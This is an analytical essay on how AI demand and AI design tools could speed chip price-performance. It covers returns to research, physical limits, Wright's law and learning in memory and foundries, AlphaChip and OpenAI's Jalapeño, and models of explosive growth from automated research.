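The problem is more serious for r, because the estimate of what the industry's research achieved includes progress that others made possible. Suppose a third of the growth in FLOP/$ came from outside research and would have happened anyway. Doubling the industry's own research would then raise growth from 26 to 43 percent, rather than to 52.

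The correction may be smaller than this for two reasons. First, companies pay for most of the research done inside the industry. They funded $45.5 billion of the $47.4 billion of research that the US semiconductor industry performed in 2021, according to NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency. But that figure leaves out university research, and nobody has measured how much chip progress depends on it. Second, outside research responds to the industry's needs, so some of it would expand along with chip companies' budgets. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links explicitly, with research in one sector making research in others more productive.

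### Physical limits

Silicon atoms sit about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so engineers can't keep making the parts of a transistor thinner forever. An r estimated from decades of shrinking transistors could therefore be a bad guide to the future. Some evidence supports this objection. The estimates after 2008 are lower than the one before, and by some industry figures the cost per transistor stopped falling around 2011.

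Davidson did not study the engineering in detail and concedes that doing so might have led to a lower forecast, but he gives three replies. The research equation already makes each doubling of FLOP/$ harder than the last, by about 14 percent when r is 5.2. His full model also lowers r towards zero as FLOP/$ approaches physical limits, so returns diminish more and more steeply. Finally, a different kind of hardware might improve faster than silicon does now.

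How much the limits matter depends on how far away they are. If r fell steadily from 5.2 to zero over the next millionfold improvement in price-performance, it would be 2.6 after a thousandfold improvement. Research growing at 17 percent would then eventually produce growth of 44 percent instead of 88. A thousandfold improvement takes about 27 years at a continuous rate of 26 percent, but only 11 years at 61 percent. On these numbers, the limits would make little difference over the next few years, but a successful research boom would reach them sooner.

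If the limit is closer, perhaps only a hundredfold away, r would halve after a tenfold improvement by the same calculation, which takes about nine years at 26 percent. But designers can still make computing cheaper without shrinking transistors, by stacking circuits, moving memory closer to the processor and cutting manufacturing costs.

In this model, a given budget would quickly increase the stock of research on a new kind of hardware, because that stock would start small. But the new hardware would have to compete with silicon, which has decades of research and working factories behind it, and early versions could be worse value than silicon chips for years.

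## Whether making more chips makes them cheaper

Engineers learn from each batch of wafers where defects arise and which machine settings work best, and this learning by doing lowers the cost of later batches. If this effect is large, AI demand makes computing cheaper by keeping factories busy, in addition to any savings from the research it funds. Economists agree that chipmakers learn from production but disagree about how much, because output and time usually increase together, and either could explain a fall in cost.

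### How a factory learns

A wafer costs about the same to process whether or not the chips on it work, so the cost of a working chip depends heavily on the yield, the share of chips that work. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90 percent of a new chip's output can be faulty at first, and that experience can bring this below 10 percent. If the yield rises from 10 to 90 percent, each working chip costs one-ninth as much.

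*Chiplet-Gym* (2024), a study of accelerator design, uses a standard formula for yield:

yield = (1 + d × A ÷ α)^(−α)

Here d is the number of defects per square centimetre, A is the area of the chip, and α describes how much the defects cluster. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) combines this formula with one for how many chips fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. The table applies both formulas to a small chip and to one the size of NVIDIA's H100, with α set to 3 for illustration.

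| Defects per cm² | Working chips per wafer, 100 mm² each | Working chips per wafer, 814 mm² each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 403 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 527 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 580 | 31 |
| 0 | 640 | 63 |

Reducing defects from 0.5 to 0.1 per square centimetre yields 44 percent more working small chips but more than six times as many working large ones. Large AI processors therefore benefit a lot from the early learning on a new process, although designers can also save some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts. Once defects have fallen to 0.1 per square centimetre, eliminating the rest could at most double the number of working large chips.

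Factories also learn to keep machines running longer and to schedule work better. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that the learning curve comes from deliberate work to improve yields, rather than being a by-product of volume. Engineers also have to wait for results no matter how many orders the factory has, because a wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to pass through an advanced process, according to a 2021 industry estimate cited in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026).

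### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

cost per unit = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

With b = 0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent. If a factory has made 1 million chips and the latest ones cost $100 each, the cost falls to $80 after a total of 2 million chips, $64 after 4 million and $51 after 8 million. The first doubling takes 1 million more chips and saves $20 per chip, while the third takes 4 million more and saves only $13.

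If AI demand doubles yearly output once and growth then returns to its old rate, cumulative output eventually reaches twice what it would have been. Chips end up 20 percent cheaper than they otherwise would be, but their cost then falls no faster than before. Their cost will keep falling faster only if output keeps growing faster than its old rate.

### Memory chips

For years, the usual estimate of the learning rate for chips was 28 percent. Irwin and Klenow traced this figure to a 1974 magazine article and a US government study that compared average prices with total output. But the first company to sell a new chip can charge a high margin until rivals arrive, so some of the later fall in price can be due to competition rather than learning.

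Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of memory chips, using quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. They had no data on each company's costs, so they inferred costs from prices, market shares and buyers' sensitivity to price, assuming that each company chose its output to maximise long-run profit. The learning rate averaged about 20 percent.

A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But its rivals together had usually made more than three times as many chips, so it learned more from theirs in total. For example, if a company has made 10 million chips and its rivals 40 million, and each rival chip counts as 0.3 of its own, its experience is equivalent to making 22 million chips (10 + 0.3 × 40). Chips made by foreign rivals counted as much as those made by domestic ones. If this still holds, AI orders placed with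 one memory maker also lower the costs of the others.

The estimates for some types of chip are less stable than the average. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as experience, the average learning rate barely changed, at 18 percent. But the estimate for 1-megabit chips dropped from 18 percent to 1 percent, and the estimate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19 percent to 32 percent.

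### Foundries

Foundries make many different chips for many customers, so they may learn at a different rate. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated it from about 17,000 survey responses in which chip designers reported what they paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019. The answer depends on whose experience counts:

| Experience that lowers a foundry's costs | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
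|---|---|---|
| Its own output on the same process | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its own output on other processes | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also foreign foundries' output on the same process | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

*From the 2026 revision of the paper. The data identify only the country of each foundry, so the model treats each country as one company.*

Over three doublings of experience, the lowest rate would reduce costs by 13 percent and the highest by 53 percent. Goldberg and colleagues prefer the highest rate because a foundry that adopts a process late starts at a lower price than the leaders did, then cuts that price slowly. The slow cuts look like weak learning if only the foundry's own experience counts, but if the leaders' experience counts too, the low starting price is also a result of learning.

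But a latecomer can also start with lower costs because it buys better machines. The economists acknowledge that their measure of learning across borders includes improvements in equipment, which may come from equipment makers' research. An earlier version of the paper, with data up to 2015, put the first two rates at 3.4 and 4.7 percent, according to NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024). The second estimate has since more than doubled, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one of these figures.

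Wafer prices can also understate the gains from learning. When a customer pays per wafer and the yield rises, each wafer gives them more working chips, so the cost per chip falls even if the wafer price doesn't.

### Experience or time?

The main alternative to Wright's law is a generalised Moore's law, which holds that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much companies produce. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond applied a version of it to 53 technologies, each with its own rate of decline.

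The two laws give the same answer when output grows steadily. If cumulative output doubles every two years and costs fall 20 percent with each doubling, costs fall 10.6 percent a year. A chip that cost $100 then costs $51 after six years, whether the forecaster applies three cuts of 20 percent or six of 10.6 percent. In general, if cumulative output grows at a continuous rate g and costs fall at a continuous rate m, Wright's law fits perfectly with an exponent b = m ÷ g, even if experience has no effect on costs.

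Now suppose AI demand doubles the growth rate, so that yearly output doubles every year instead of every two. Cumulative output responds gradually because it includes all earlier production. After t years, it is (1 + 2^t) ÷ 2 times its starting level.

| Years after the change | Cumulative output | Cost under Wright's law | Cost if only time matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 1.5 | $88 | $89 |
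| 2 | 2.5 | $74 | $80 |
| 4 | 8.5 | $50 | $64 |
| 6 | 32.5 | $33 | $51 |

After one year the forecasts differ by only 2 percent, which a small change in profit margins could hide. After six years, chips are 36 percent cheaper under Wright's law.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several others on 62 technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

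Even this small advantage is weak evidence for learning. Nagy and colleagues used the actual later output to forecast cost with Wright's law, but only the date with Moore's law. A real forecaster would have to predict output too. Production had also grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case, so the data contained few of the sudden changes in output that could help distinguish the two laws.

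### When lower prices cause the sales

Cheaper chips also sell better, so a link between output and cost can run the other way. Nordhaus, in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, shows that estimates of learning are generally too high as a result. His model has two equations:

fall in cost = h + b × growth in output

growth in output = ε × fall in cost + z

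Here h is progress that would happen anyway, ε is the price elasticity of demand and z is growth in demand from causes other than price. Suppose prices follow costs, there is no learning (b = 0), costs fall 10 percent a year, the elasticity is 1.5 and other demand growth is 5 percent a year. Output then grows 20 percent a year (1.5 × 10 + 5). An economist who compares costs with cumulative output would find b = 0.5 (10 ÷ 20), which implies a learning rate of 29 percent, although the true rate is zero.

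AI chips are an even clearer example. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year. If cumulative computing power has grown at the same pace, the 49 percent yearly gain in performance per dollar implies a learning rate of 26 percent. But computing power sold equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar, so better chips raise it automatically. If spending had stayed flat, the same calculation would give a learning rate of 50 percent, regardless of why the chips improved.

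If chipmakers' costs do fall as they gain production experience, this reverse link strengthens the feedback loop. With a learning rate of 20 percent and a demand elasticity of 1.5, each percentage point of extra demand growth from outside the loop raises output growth by about 1.9 points. The extra production lowers costs, which brings in more buyers, whose purchases lower costs again. This assumes that suppliers pass the savings on.

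### Evidence from a war

To separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time, economists need a large change in demand that falling costs did not cause. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War as such a case. The government bought what the fighting required and put fast delivery ahead of price. Output rose quickly, levelled off and then fell, so cumulative output didn't follow time as closely as it usually does.

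Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. This fits a model in which costs depend on accumulated experience better than one in which they depend on the current scale of production.

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of cost decline due to time |
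|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices across seven branches of military supply | 12% | 7% | 54% |

*Learning rates calculated from the study's coefficients.*

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time each explain roughly half of the fall in costs. The third row is the weakest evidence because its estimate for experience is not statistically significant once the model includes time. The effect also varied widely between products. An earlier study of a Boeing bomber plant found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed.

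This is the best evidence that demand itself can reduce costs, but it doesn't apply directly to chips. Wartime factories mostly made fixed designs in huge numbers. Boeing, for example, settled the main design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of nearly 7,000. Chipmakers, by contrast, change designs and processes every few years. The study also has no product-level data on research, so the effect it attributes to experience may include the effect of research that the orders paid for.

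If chips followed the same equal split, the cost after six years in the earlier example would be about $41, between the $33 under Wright's law and the $51 if only time mattered.

### What the AI boom could show

Falling prices can't explain most of the jump in accelerator spending from 2023 to 2024, so economists could use that jump, like the wartime surge, to test whether additional output lowers costs.

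The test would need quarterly data on output, yields and production costs, starting before the boom. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would suit it well, because AI takes almost all of both. Economists could compare them with older packaging methods and ordinary memory, which benefit from much of the same general progress but received fewer AI orders. If companies learn a lot from production, costs should fall faster where cumulative output has grown faster. The comparison would also need to account for companies moving research towards AI products.

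No published study appears to have measured whether making more AI chips makes them cheaper. Goldberg and colleagues' price data stop in 2019, and chipmakers rarely disclose yields or the cost of a particular product. Epoch AI's quarterly figures use purchase prices, which include sellers' profits.

The H100's price is weak evidence of whether making more chips lowers the cost of making them. Quarterly spending on the H100 and the closely related H200 rose from $1.8 billion in early 2023 to $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024, so cumulative output probably doubled at least three times. At a learning rate of 20 percent, three doublings would roughly halve the cost of making each chip. But an H100 costs only about $3,300 to make, by the analysts' estimate given earlier, so halving that would save about 5 percent of its $30,000 price. The price had fallen by 13 percent by late 2025, which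 could reflect learning, lower margins or the arrival of better chips.

AI orders also add much more experience in some parts of the supply chain than in others. AI used only about 12 percent of advanced logic in 2025. Suppose that before 2025, foundries had made three years' worth of advanced logic wafers at the 2025 rate. If AI companies had then doubled their 2025 orders and other orders had stayed the same, cumulative output would have been 3 percent higher by the end of the year. At a 20 percent learning rate, that would have lowered costs by only about 1 percent. The effect could grow, since *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video generation, forecasts that AI's share of advanced logic will rise considerably.

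In packaging, the effect could already be large. Outside estimates of TSMC's capacity suggest it could have packaged about 950,000 wafers in 2024 and 2025 combined. If it had packaged 300,000 before then, its cumulative output would have roughly quadrupled, and at a 20 percent learning rate the cost per wafer would have fallen by more than a third. Buyers may not have received much of the saving while packaging was scarce.

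### Starting again with each process

Wright's law assumes that experience keeps its value, but each new process makes some of it obsolete. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Goldberg and colleagues are more optimistic about foundries. In their preferred estimate, a wafer made on another process adds about 18 percent as much experience as one made on the same process. By that estimate, TSMC's experience with older processes would help it with each new one, but much less than making the same number of wafers on the new process would.

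Costs can therefore fall quickly within each process even when long-run progress is slow. If the cost per transistor on one process falls from 100 to 51 over three doublings of output, and the next process starts at 105 and improves at the same rate, its cost reaches 54. The cost nearly halves on each process, but transistors on the second end up slightly more expensive than on the first.

New processes may now be raising the cost of each transistor. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that the cost of a given area of wafer is rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, writes that the cost of making a transistor starts to rise at the smallest sizes. Suppose a new process fits 30 percent more transistors into the same area but each wafer costs 50 percent more. At the same level of experience, each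 transistor costs 15 percent more than on the old process. If the cost per wafer falls 20 percent each time the total number made doubles, the foundry would have to make about 56 percent more wafers on the new process than it had made on the old one to bring the cost per transistor back to the old level.

AI demand can supply some of the sales volume that advanced chips need. Kressel argues that only applications needing the highest performance justify the most advanced chips, which limits them to high-volume products such as smartphones and large cloud systems. More AI orders also help a new process reach good yields sooner. They help less with an established process, such as the 3-nanometre one that TSMC is now expanding. Each further doubling of cumulative output takes more wafers than the last, and the manufacturer has probably already removed the easiest defects.

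## AI systems that help design chips

Better AI can speed up chip progress even if nobody spends more on chips, because AI systems can do part of the research. Chip companies are short of engineers, but a developer can start thousands of copies of an AI model in a day. How much this helps depends on which parts of the work those copies can do.

### What AI does at each stage

Engineers start with an architecture, which sets out the chip's processing units and memories and how data moves between them. They then describe the circuits in a kind of code called RTL. As Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* explains, software turns this code into logic gates, places the gates on the silicon and routes the wires. Engineers run this software many times and check the result before tape-out, when they send the finished design to the foundry.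 The foundry's engineers develop the manufacturing process.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market for chip design software, and all three released new AI agents in 2026. The logic, verification and layout savings in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026), which collected claims by these companies, their customers and Empyrean, a Chinese competitor.

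| Stage | What AI does in 2026 | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Proposes mechanisms and writes simulators to test them | A proposal in 10–20 minutes |
| Logic | Writes and rewrites RTL | 10–30% higher productivity in writing code |
| Verification | Writes tests, runs simulations and traces faults | 25–40% less debugging time; one five-week loop cut to less than a day |
| Layout | Searches for better placements and runs the layout tools | One task cut from four weeks to one |
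| Manufacturing process | Suggests machine settings and helps calculate mask patterns | Half the cost of reaching a target, in a simulation |

The architecture figure comes from *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026), which tested whether a general-purpose language model could invent new hardware mechanisms. The model read the first three pages of each of 95 recent research papers and wrote down the problem without the solution. Other copies of the model proposed five solutions to each problem and compared them with the published one. They rated 471 of the 475 proposals as viable, and 232 of those matched the published mechanism.

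This evidence is weaker than it looks because a language model judged the designs, nobody built them, and another passage of the same paper gives different figures (165 attempts, 32 percent of them exact matches). Sankaralingam also argues that the scarce skill in architecture is finding the right problem, and human researchers had already found all the problems used in this test.

The largest claimed savings are in verification, where language models can use their coding ability and simulations provide a clear pass or fail. But the savings tend to shrink as the task gets broader. Synopsys claims that its agents validate RTL up to 50 times as fast as its older tools. It claims a twofold speedup, or fivefold in select cases, for going from a written specification to verified code, which takes a team four to six months.

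Layout is harder to speed up because the tools are slow. Cadence's Rob Knoth told Tom's Hardware that a single run can take days to weeks, and an AI agent has to wait for the result just as an engineer does. Layout also has no simple pass-or-fail test, since a change that saves power may make the chip slower.

Evidence is thinnest for manufacturing. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik et al., 2023) tested how cheaply engineers and algorithms could tune a simulated etching process. The engineers made faster progress at first, but the algorithms were more efficient close to the target. Having engineers start and algorithms finish halved the cost compared with using engineers alone. Computers also calculate the mask patterns that a lithography machine prints. NVIDIA reported in 2024 that moving this work to GPUs made it 40 to 60 times as fast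 and that generative AI then doubled that speed, so most of the gain came from the hardware.

### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip arranges the large blocks on a chip, a task called floorplanning. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Nature, 2021). A section of a chip can contain dozens or hundreds of these blocks, mostly memories, and millions of small logic cells. Good placement keeps the wires short, which saves power and lets signals arrive sooner.

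AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. A neural network reads the list of components and connections and places the large components on a grid one at a time. A simpler method then fills in clusters of small cells, and the program scores the finished layout:

score = −(wire length + a × congestion + b × density)

Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, density measures how tightly the cells are packed, and a and b are weights. The program can calculate this score much faster than commercial tools can run a full evaluation. It then adjusts the network to make high-scoring placements more likely and starts again. Google first trained the network on earlier chip sections, so that it would not have to learn each new one from scratch. In the Nature paper, Google reported that the program took under six hours to produce layouts as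 good as or better than those that had taken human engineers months.

Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip in three generations of TPU. AlphaChip laid out 10 sections of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of the next chip, Trillium. Wires in those sections were 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 percent shorter, respectively, than in human experts' layouts. Google has not described AlphaChip's progress in detail since then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

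Other researchers doubted that the method beat existing software. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the parts of the program Google had not released and tested it on public circuits. It generally did worse than commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. They also found that Google's program took starting positions from a commercial tool, which the Nature paper had not made clear, and that its results got worse without them. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that the Nature paper left out data needed to check its results and compared AlphaChip with weak alternatives. Nature reviewed the paper and in 2024 published an addendum with more detail instead of retracting it.

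Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They pointed out that Cheng and colleagues had not trained the network on earlier chips, had used one-twentieth as many programs to gather experience and half as many GPUs, and had stopped training too early. The public circuits also used much older manufacturing processes than Google's chips. Goldie and colleagues said they had repeated the work without the starting positions and the results were no worse.

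The reply is convincing about training, because AlphaChip's main advantage is supposed to come from what it learns from earlier chips, and a test without that training can't show whether it exists. But the critics' complaint about comparisons still stands. Google has used the layouts in three generations of TPU, which shows that its engineers found them good enough to manufacture but doesn't show that the best conventional software would have done worse. The published wire lengths compare AlphaChip only with human designers.

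Even on Google's figures, the effect on the hardware trend is small, because making the wires in some sections of a chip 6 percent shorter does not make the chip 6 percent faster or cheaper.

### AlphaEvolve and circuits rewritten by AI

AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves many kinds of programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe the method in *AlphaEvolve*. Engineers supply a working program and an automatic test that scores it. Google's Gemini models generate changes, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

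AlphaEvolve edited a TPU's RTL to remove unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. Verification confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming TPU. According to the AlphaEvolve paper, the standard tools later in the design process found the same saving on their own. AlphaEvolve produced larger gains by improving software for existing chips. It sped up a key calculation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent, and it found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity.

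OpenAI reported larger circuit improvements for Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom to run trained models. At an industry conference in August 2026, it compared human baselines with circuits that AI had helped design. According to Tom's Hardware, the AI-assisted version of a 16-bit multiplier was 56 percent better, a circuit for 4-bit multiplication and addition was 21 percent better, and the units that multiply matrices took up 10 percent less area.

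The last of these figures is the most useful for judging a whole chip. If the matrix units filled the chip, shrinking them by 10 percent would make room for 11 percent more of them, equal to about four months of progress at the pre-boom rate of 40 percent a year. Memory, links and control circuits also take up space, so the real gain is smaller. The 56 percent gain applies to one component inside the matrix units, so it has a much smaller effect on the whole chip.

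OpenAI's models have also improved parts of AMD's next flagship GPU design by up to 14 percent on a combined measure of power, performance and area, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. The gains on AMD's ordinary processors were below 10 percent. OpenAI says this amounts to doing a year of conventional work in less than five months.

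OpenAI also had its models optimise two small, open-source processor designs. A design scored zero if it stopped working or grew to more than 16 times its original area. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored highest at the lowest cost, and the models did better when they redesigned a processor from its specification than when they edited existing code. This suggests that AI could find larger gains if engineers gave it more freedom. But small processors with a generous area limit are much easier to improve than a commercial GPU whose designers have already worked hard to minimise its area.

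### Time saved and chips improved

Jalapeño is also the best evidence that AI can shorten a whole design project. A team averaging fewer than 100 people took nine months to go from the first RTL to tape-out, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that this usually takes 18 to 24 months.

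AI probably deserves only part of the credit. Ho says the team was very talented and avoided difficult techniques such as stacking circuits in layers, and Broadcom did much of the physical design. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to stress the role of its models, because it will share revenue with Synopsys from GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to operate chip-design software.

The rest of the project took longer than the nine-month RTL stage. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date the start of design work to the middle of 2024 and put tape-out about 16 months later. The first chips came back from the factory in May 2026. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned start of deployment, with a broader rollout due in 2027. The project would then take about 30 months from the start of design to first use.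 If the RTL stage had taken 18 to 24 months, the total would have been 39 to 45 months. The shorter RTL stage therefore cut the project's length by roughly a quarter to a third.

Finishing chips sooner gives buyers a one-time gain, as a switch to yearly releases does. If chips normally improve by 40 percent a year and every new chip arrives nine months earlier, buyers have chips about 29 percent better than they otherwise would. The yearly rate of improvement rises only if engineers use the saved time for more research. The research equation from the earlier section implies that 20 percent more research each year would at first raise the growth of FLOP/$ from a continuous rate of 26 percent to about 31 percent.

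Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 when each runs at its highest throughput, if the chips draw their rated power. The AI-optimised circuits could add at most about 11 percent to arithmetic speed, so most of this advantage must come from something else. OpenAI's engineers chose the architecture and built it solely to serve language models. OpenAI has not published a price or a production cost, so the results give little information about computing per dollar.

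### Delays that remain

Faster design work doesn't shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory. A wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to go through an advanced process, so a few rounds of test chips can take most of a year. Suppose a team needs three rounds, each with 16 weeks of manufacturing and 8 weeks of analysis, for a total of 72 weeks. If AI cuts the analysis to one week per round, the total falls by only 29 percent, to 51 weeks, although the analysis is eight times as fast. AI would help more if it also made one round unnecessary, since two rounds at the new speed would take 34 weeks.

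A fast and successful design can still need revision. The second version of Jalapeño delivers up to 25 percent more performance per watt than the first, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the original design had oversights. But after chips are manufactured, AI can make them useful sooner. Infobae reports that OpenAI's models took about 40 hours to raise Jalapeño's speed on one important calculation from 0.31 percent to 88.94 percent of its theoretical limit.

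Two people wrote the specification for Architect Labs' Redwood chip, and the company says its AI then produced and verified the circuits and firmware. The whole design took less than two weeks. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, but no factory has made Redwood itself. Its claimed 3.4-fold advantage in performance per watt over a small NVIDIA computer is a projection.

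Process engineers face similar waits, because they have to run real wafers to test new settings. A new factory still takes three to five years to reach full output. These delays also limit how often it is worth designing a new chip. Ho doubts that OpenAI would complete such fast projects back to back, "because the technology will not be ready for that." He said he would not replace a fleet of chips for a gain of 2 percent.

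### Forethought's three loops

So far, people still make the main decisions and AI speeds up their work. Forethought asks what would happen if AI did all of it. Its essay adds a software loop, in which AI finds better algorithms, to the two hardware loops:

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
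| Software | All research at AI developers | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | All design and research at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | All work in building and running factories, with robots | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

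*Each chance is for one loop by itself and ignores regulation and other human obstacles.*

"Accelerates" here means that each step forward in AI's abilities takes less time than the last. Automation would boost progress at first in any case, but progress could then slow down again. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology together and 90 percent for all three loops. It calls these numbers very rough.

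The chances that progress accelerates depend on r, the returns to research, in each loop. If AI does all the research and r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before. If r is 4, each takes about 40 percent less time than the one before. In that case, if the first doubling took 24 months, the second would take 14 and the third 8 or 9, ignoring delays in making chips.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimate r for each loop. For software, they settle on about 1, possibly slightly higher. Measurements in different fields range from 0.8 in computer chess to 3.5 in programs that solve logic problems. For chip technology, they start from the historical estimate of about 5 and adjust it three times:

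- People's thinking is only part of chip research, which also needs laboratories and machines. They assume it is 60 percent of the total, which lowers r to about 3.
- Better chips let a developer run more copies of an AI researcher and also train a more capable one. They estimate that this doubles r to about 6.
- The easiest improvements come first, so r should fall over time, perhaps to about 4.

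They allow for a further reduction because chips are approaching physical limits, but still expect r to be comfortably above 1.

The second adjustment is the most generous, since it assumes that developers keep training larger models as computing gets cheaper and that larger models keep getting better at chip research. Without it, and with the same one-third reduction in the last step, r would be 2, which is still enough for acceleration. But the starting value of 5 is for FLOP/$. If progress depended on transistors per dollar instead, the starting value would be about 1.9, as estimated in the earlier section, and the same steps would give an r of about 1.5 with the second adjustment and 0.8 without it. A 65 percent chance seems reasonable given how much the result depends on these choices.

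Chip production is the loop most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Output therefore doubles at least once for each doubling of input unless raw materials run short, and more than once (r > 1) if the robots also improve. This loop will probably be the last to start, because it needs robots that can do every job from mining to maintenance.

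### The condition for explosive growth

Explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising without limit, may not require full automation. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues model linked research fields and find that growth becomes explosive when technological and economic feedback are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. Technological feedback includes better chips running more AI researchers, and economic feedback includes higher output paying for more research.

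With only software and chip research, and without the economic feedback, the condition reduces to:

(share of software research automated × r for software) + (share of hardware research automated × r for hardware) > 1

The shares run from 0 to 1. Each r measures how strongly progress in that field responds to research, so a field contributes more if AI does more of its research or if its research produces more progress. Estimates of r are about 1 for software and about 5 for hardware. With these values, AI would reach the threshold of 1 by automating all software research and no hardware research (1 × 1 = 1), or 20 percent of hardware research and no software research (0.2 × 5 = 1).

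Twenty percent is enough because the added AI labour exactly offsets the rising difficulty of research. With an r of 5, each doubling of FLOP/$ takes about 15 percent more research than the last. Each doubling also doubles the AI labour that a fixed budget can run. In this kind of model, doubling the labour on 20 percent of the work multiplies total research by 2^0.2, an increase of about 15 percent.

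However, just passing the threshold changes little for a long time. The table shows the hardware loop alone, with human research held constant and FLOP/$ initially growing at 40 percent a year.

| Share of hardware research automated | Growth rate after a 32-fold improvement in FLOP/$ | Time until the growth rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 times the starting rate | never |
| 10% | 0.7 times | never |
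| 20% | unchanged | never |
| 25% | 1.2 times | 30 years |
| 40% | 2 times | 7 years |
| 100% | 16 times | 2 years |

*r = 5, with no delay in making chips and no initial boost from automation.*

At 25 percent automation, the growth rate takes 30 years to double. By then FLOP/$ would have improved a millionfold, which is the most Forethought thinks chip technology can improve. Growth would be explosive in the mathematical sense, but chips would reach their physical limits before the growth rate had more than doubled.

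Combined feedback loops could be much faster. Davidson and colleagues simulate full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other fields. Using recent trends in AI, they find that growth becomes infinite within six years. This is impossible in a real economy, so the result means that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it. In the simplified condition, this case gives 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25. If r for software were 0.7 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.95 and growth would not be explosive. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 for software, so this case could fall on either side of the threshold.

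### Tasks that AI can't do

The 20 percent threshold assumes that more AI labour on some tasks can make up for a lack of people on others, which often isn't true of chip projects. If AI writes test programs a thousand times as fast but engineers still have to approve the design, the time they need for approval limits how soon the project can finish.

Suppose AI takes over 20 percent of the work, people do the rest, and every project needs both parts in fixed proportions. The table compares this assumption with the more flexible one behind the threshold.

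| AI labour available | Total research if AI can make up for people | Total research if every task is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 times as much | 3.98 | 1.25 |

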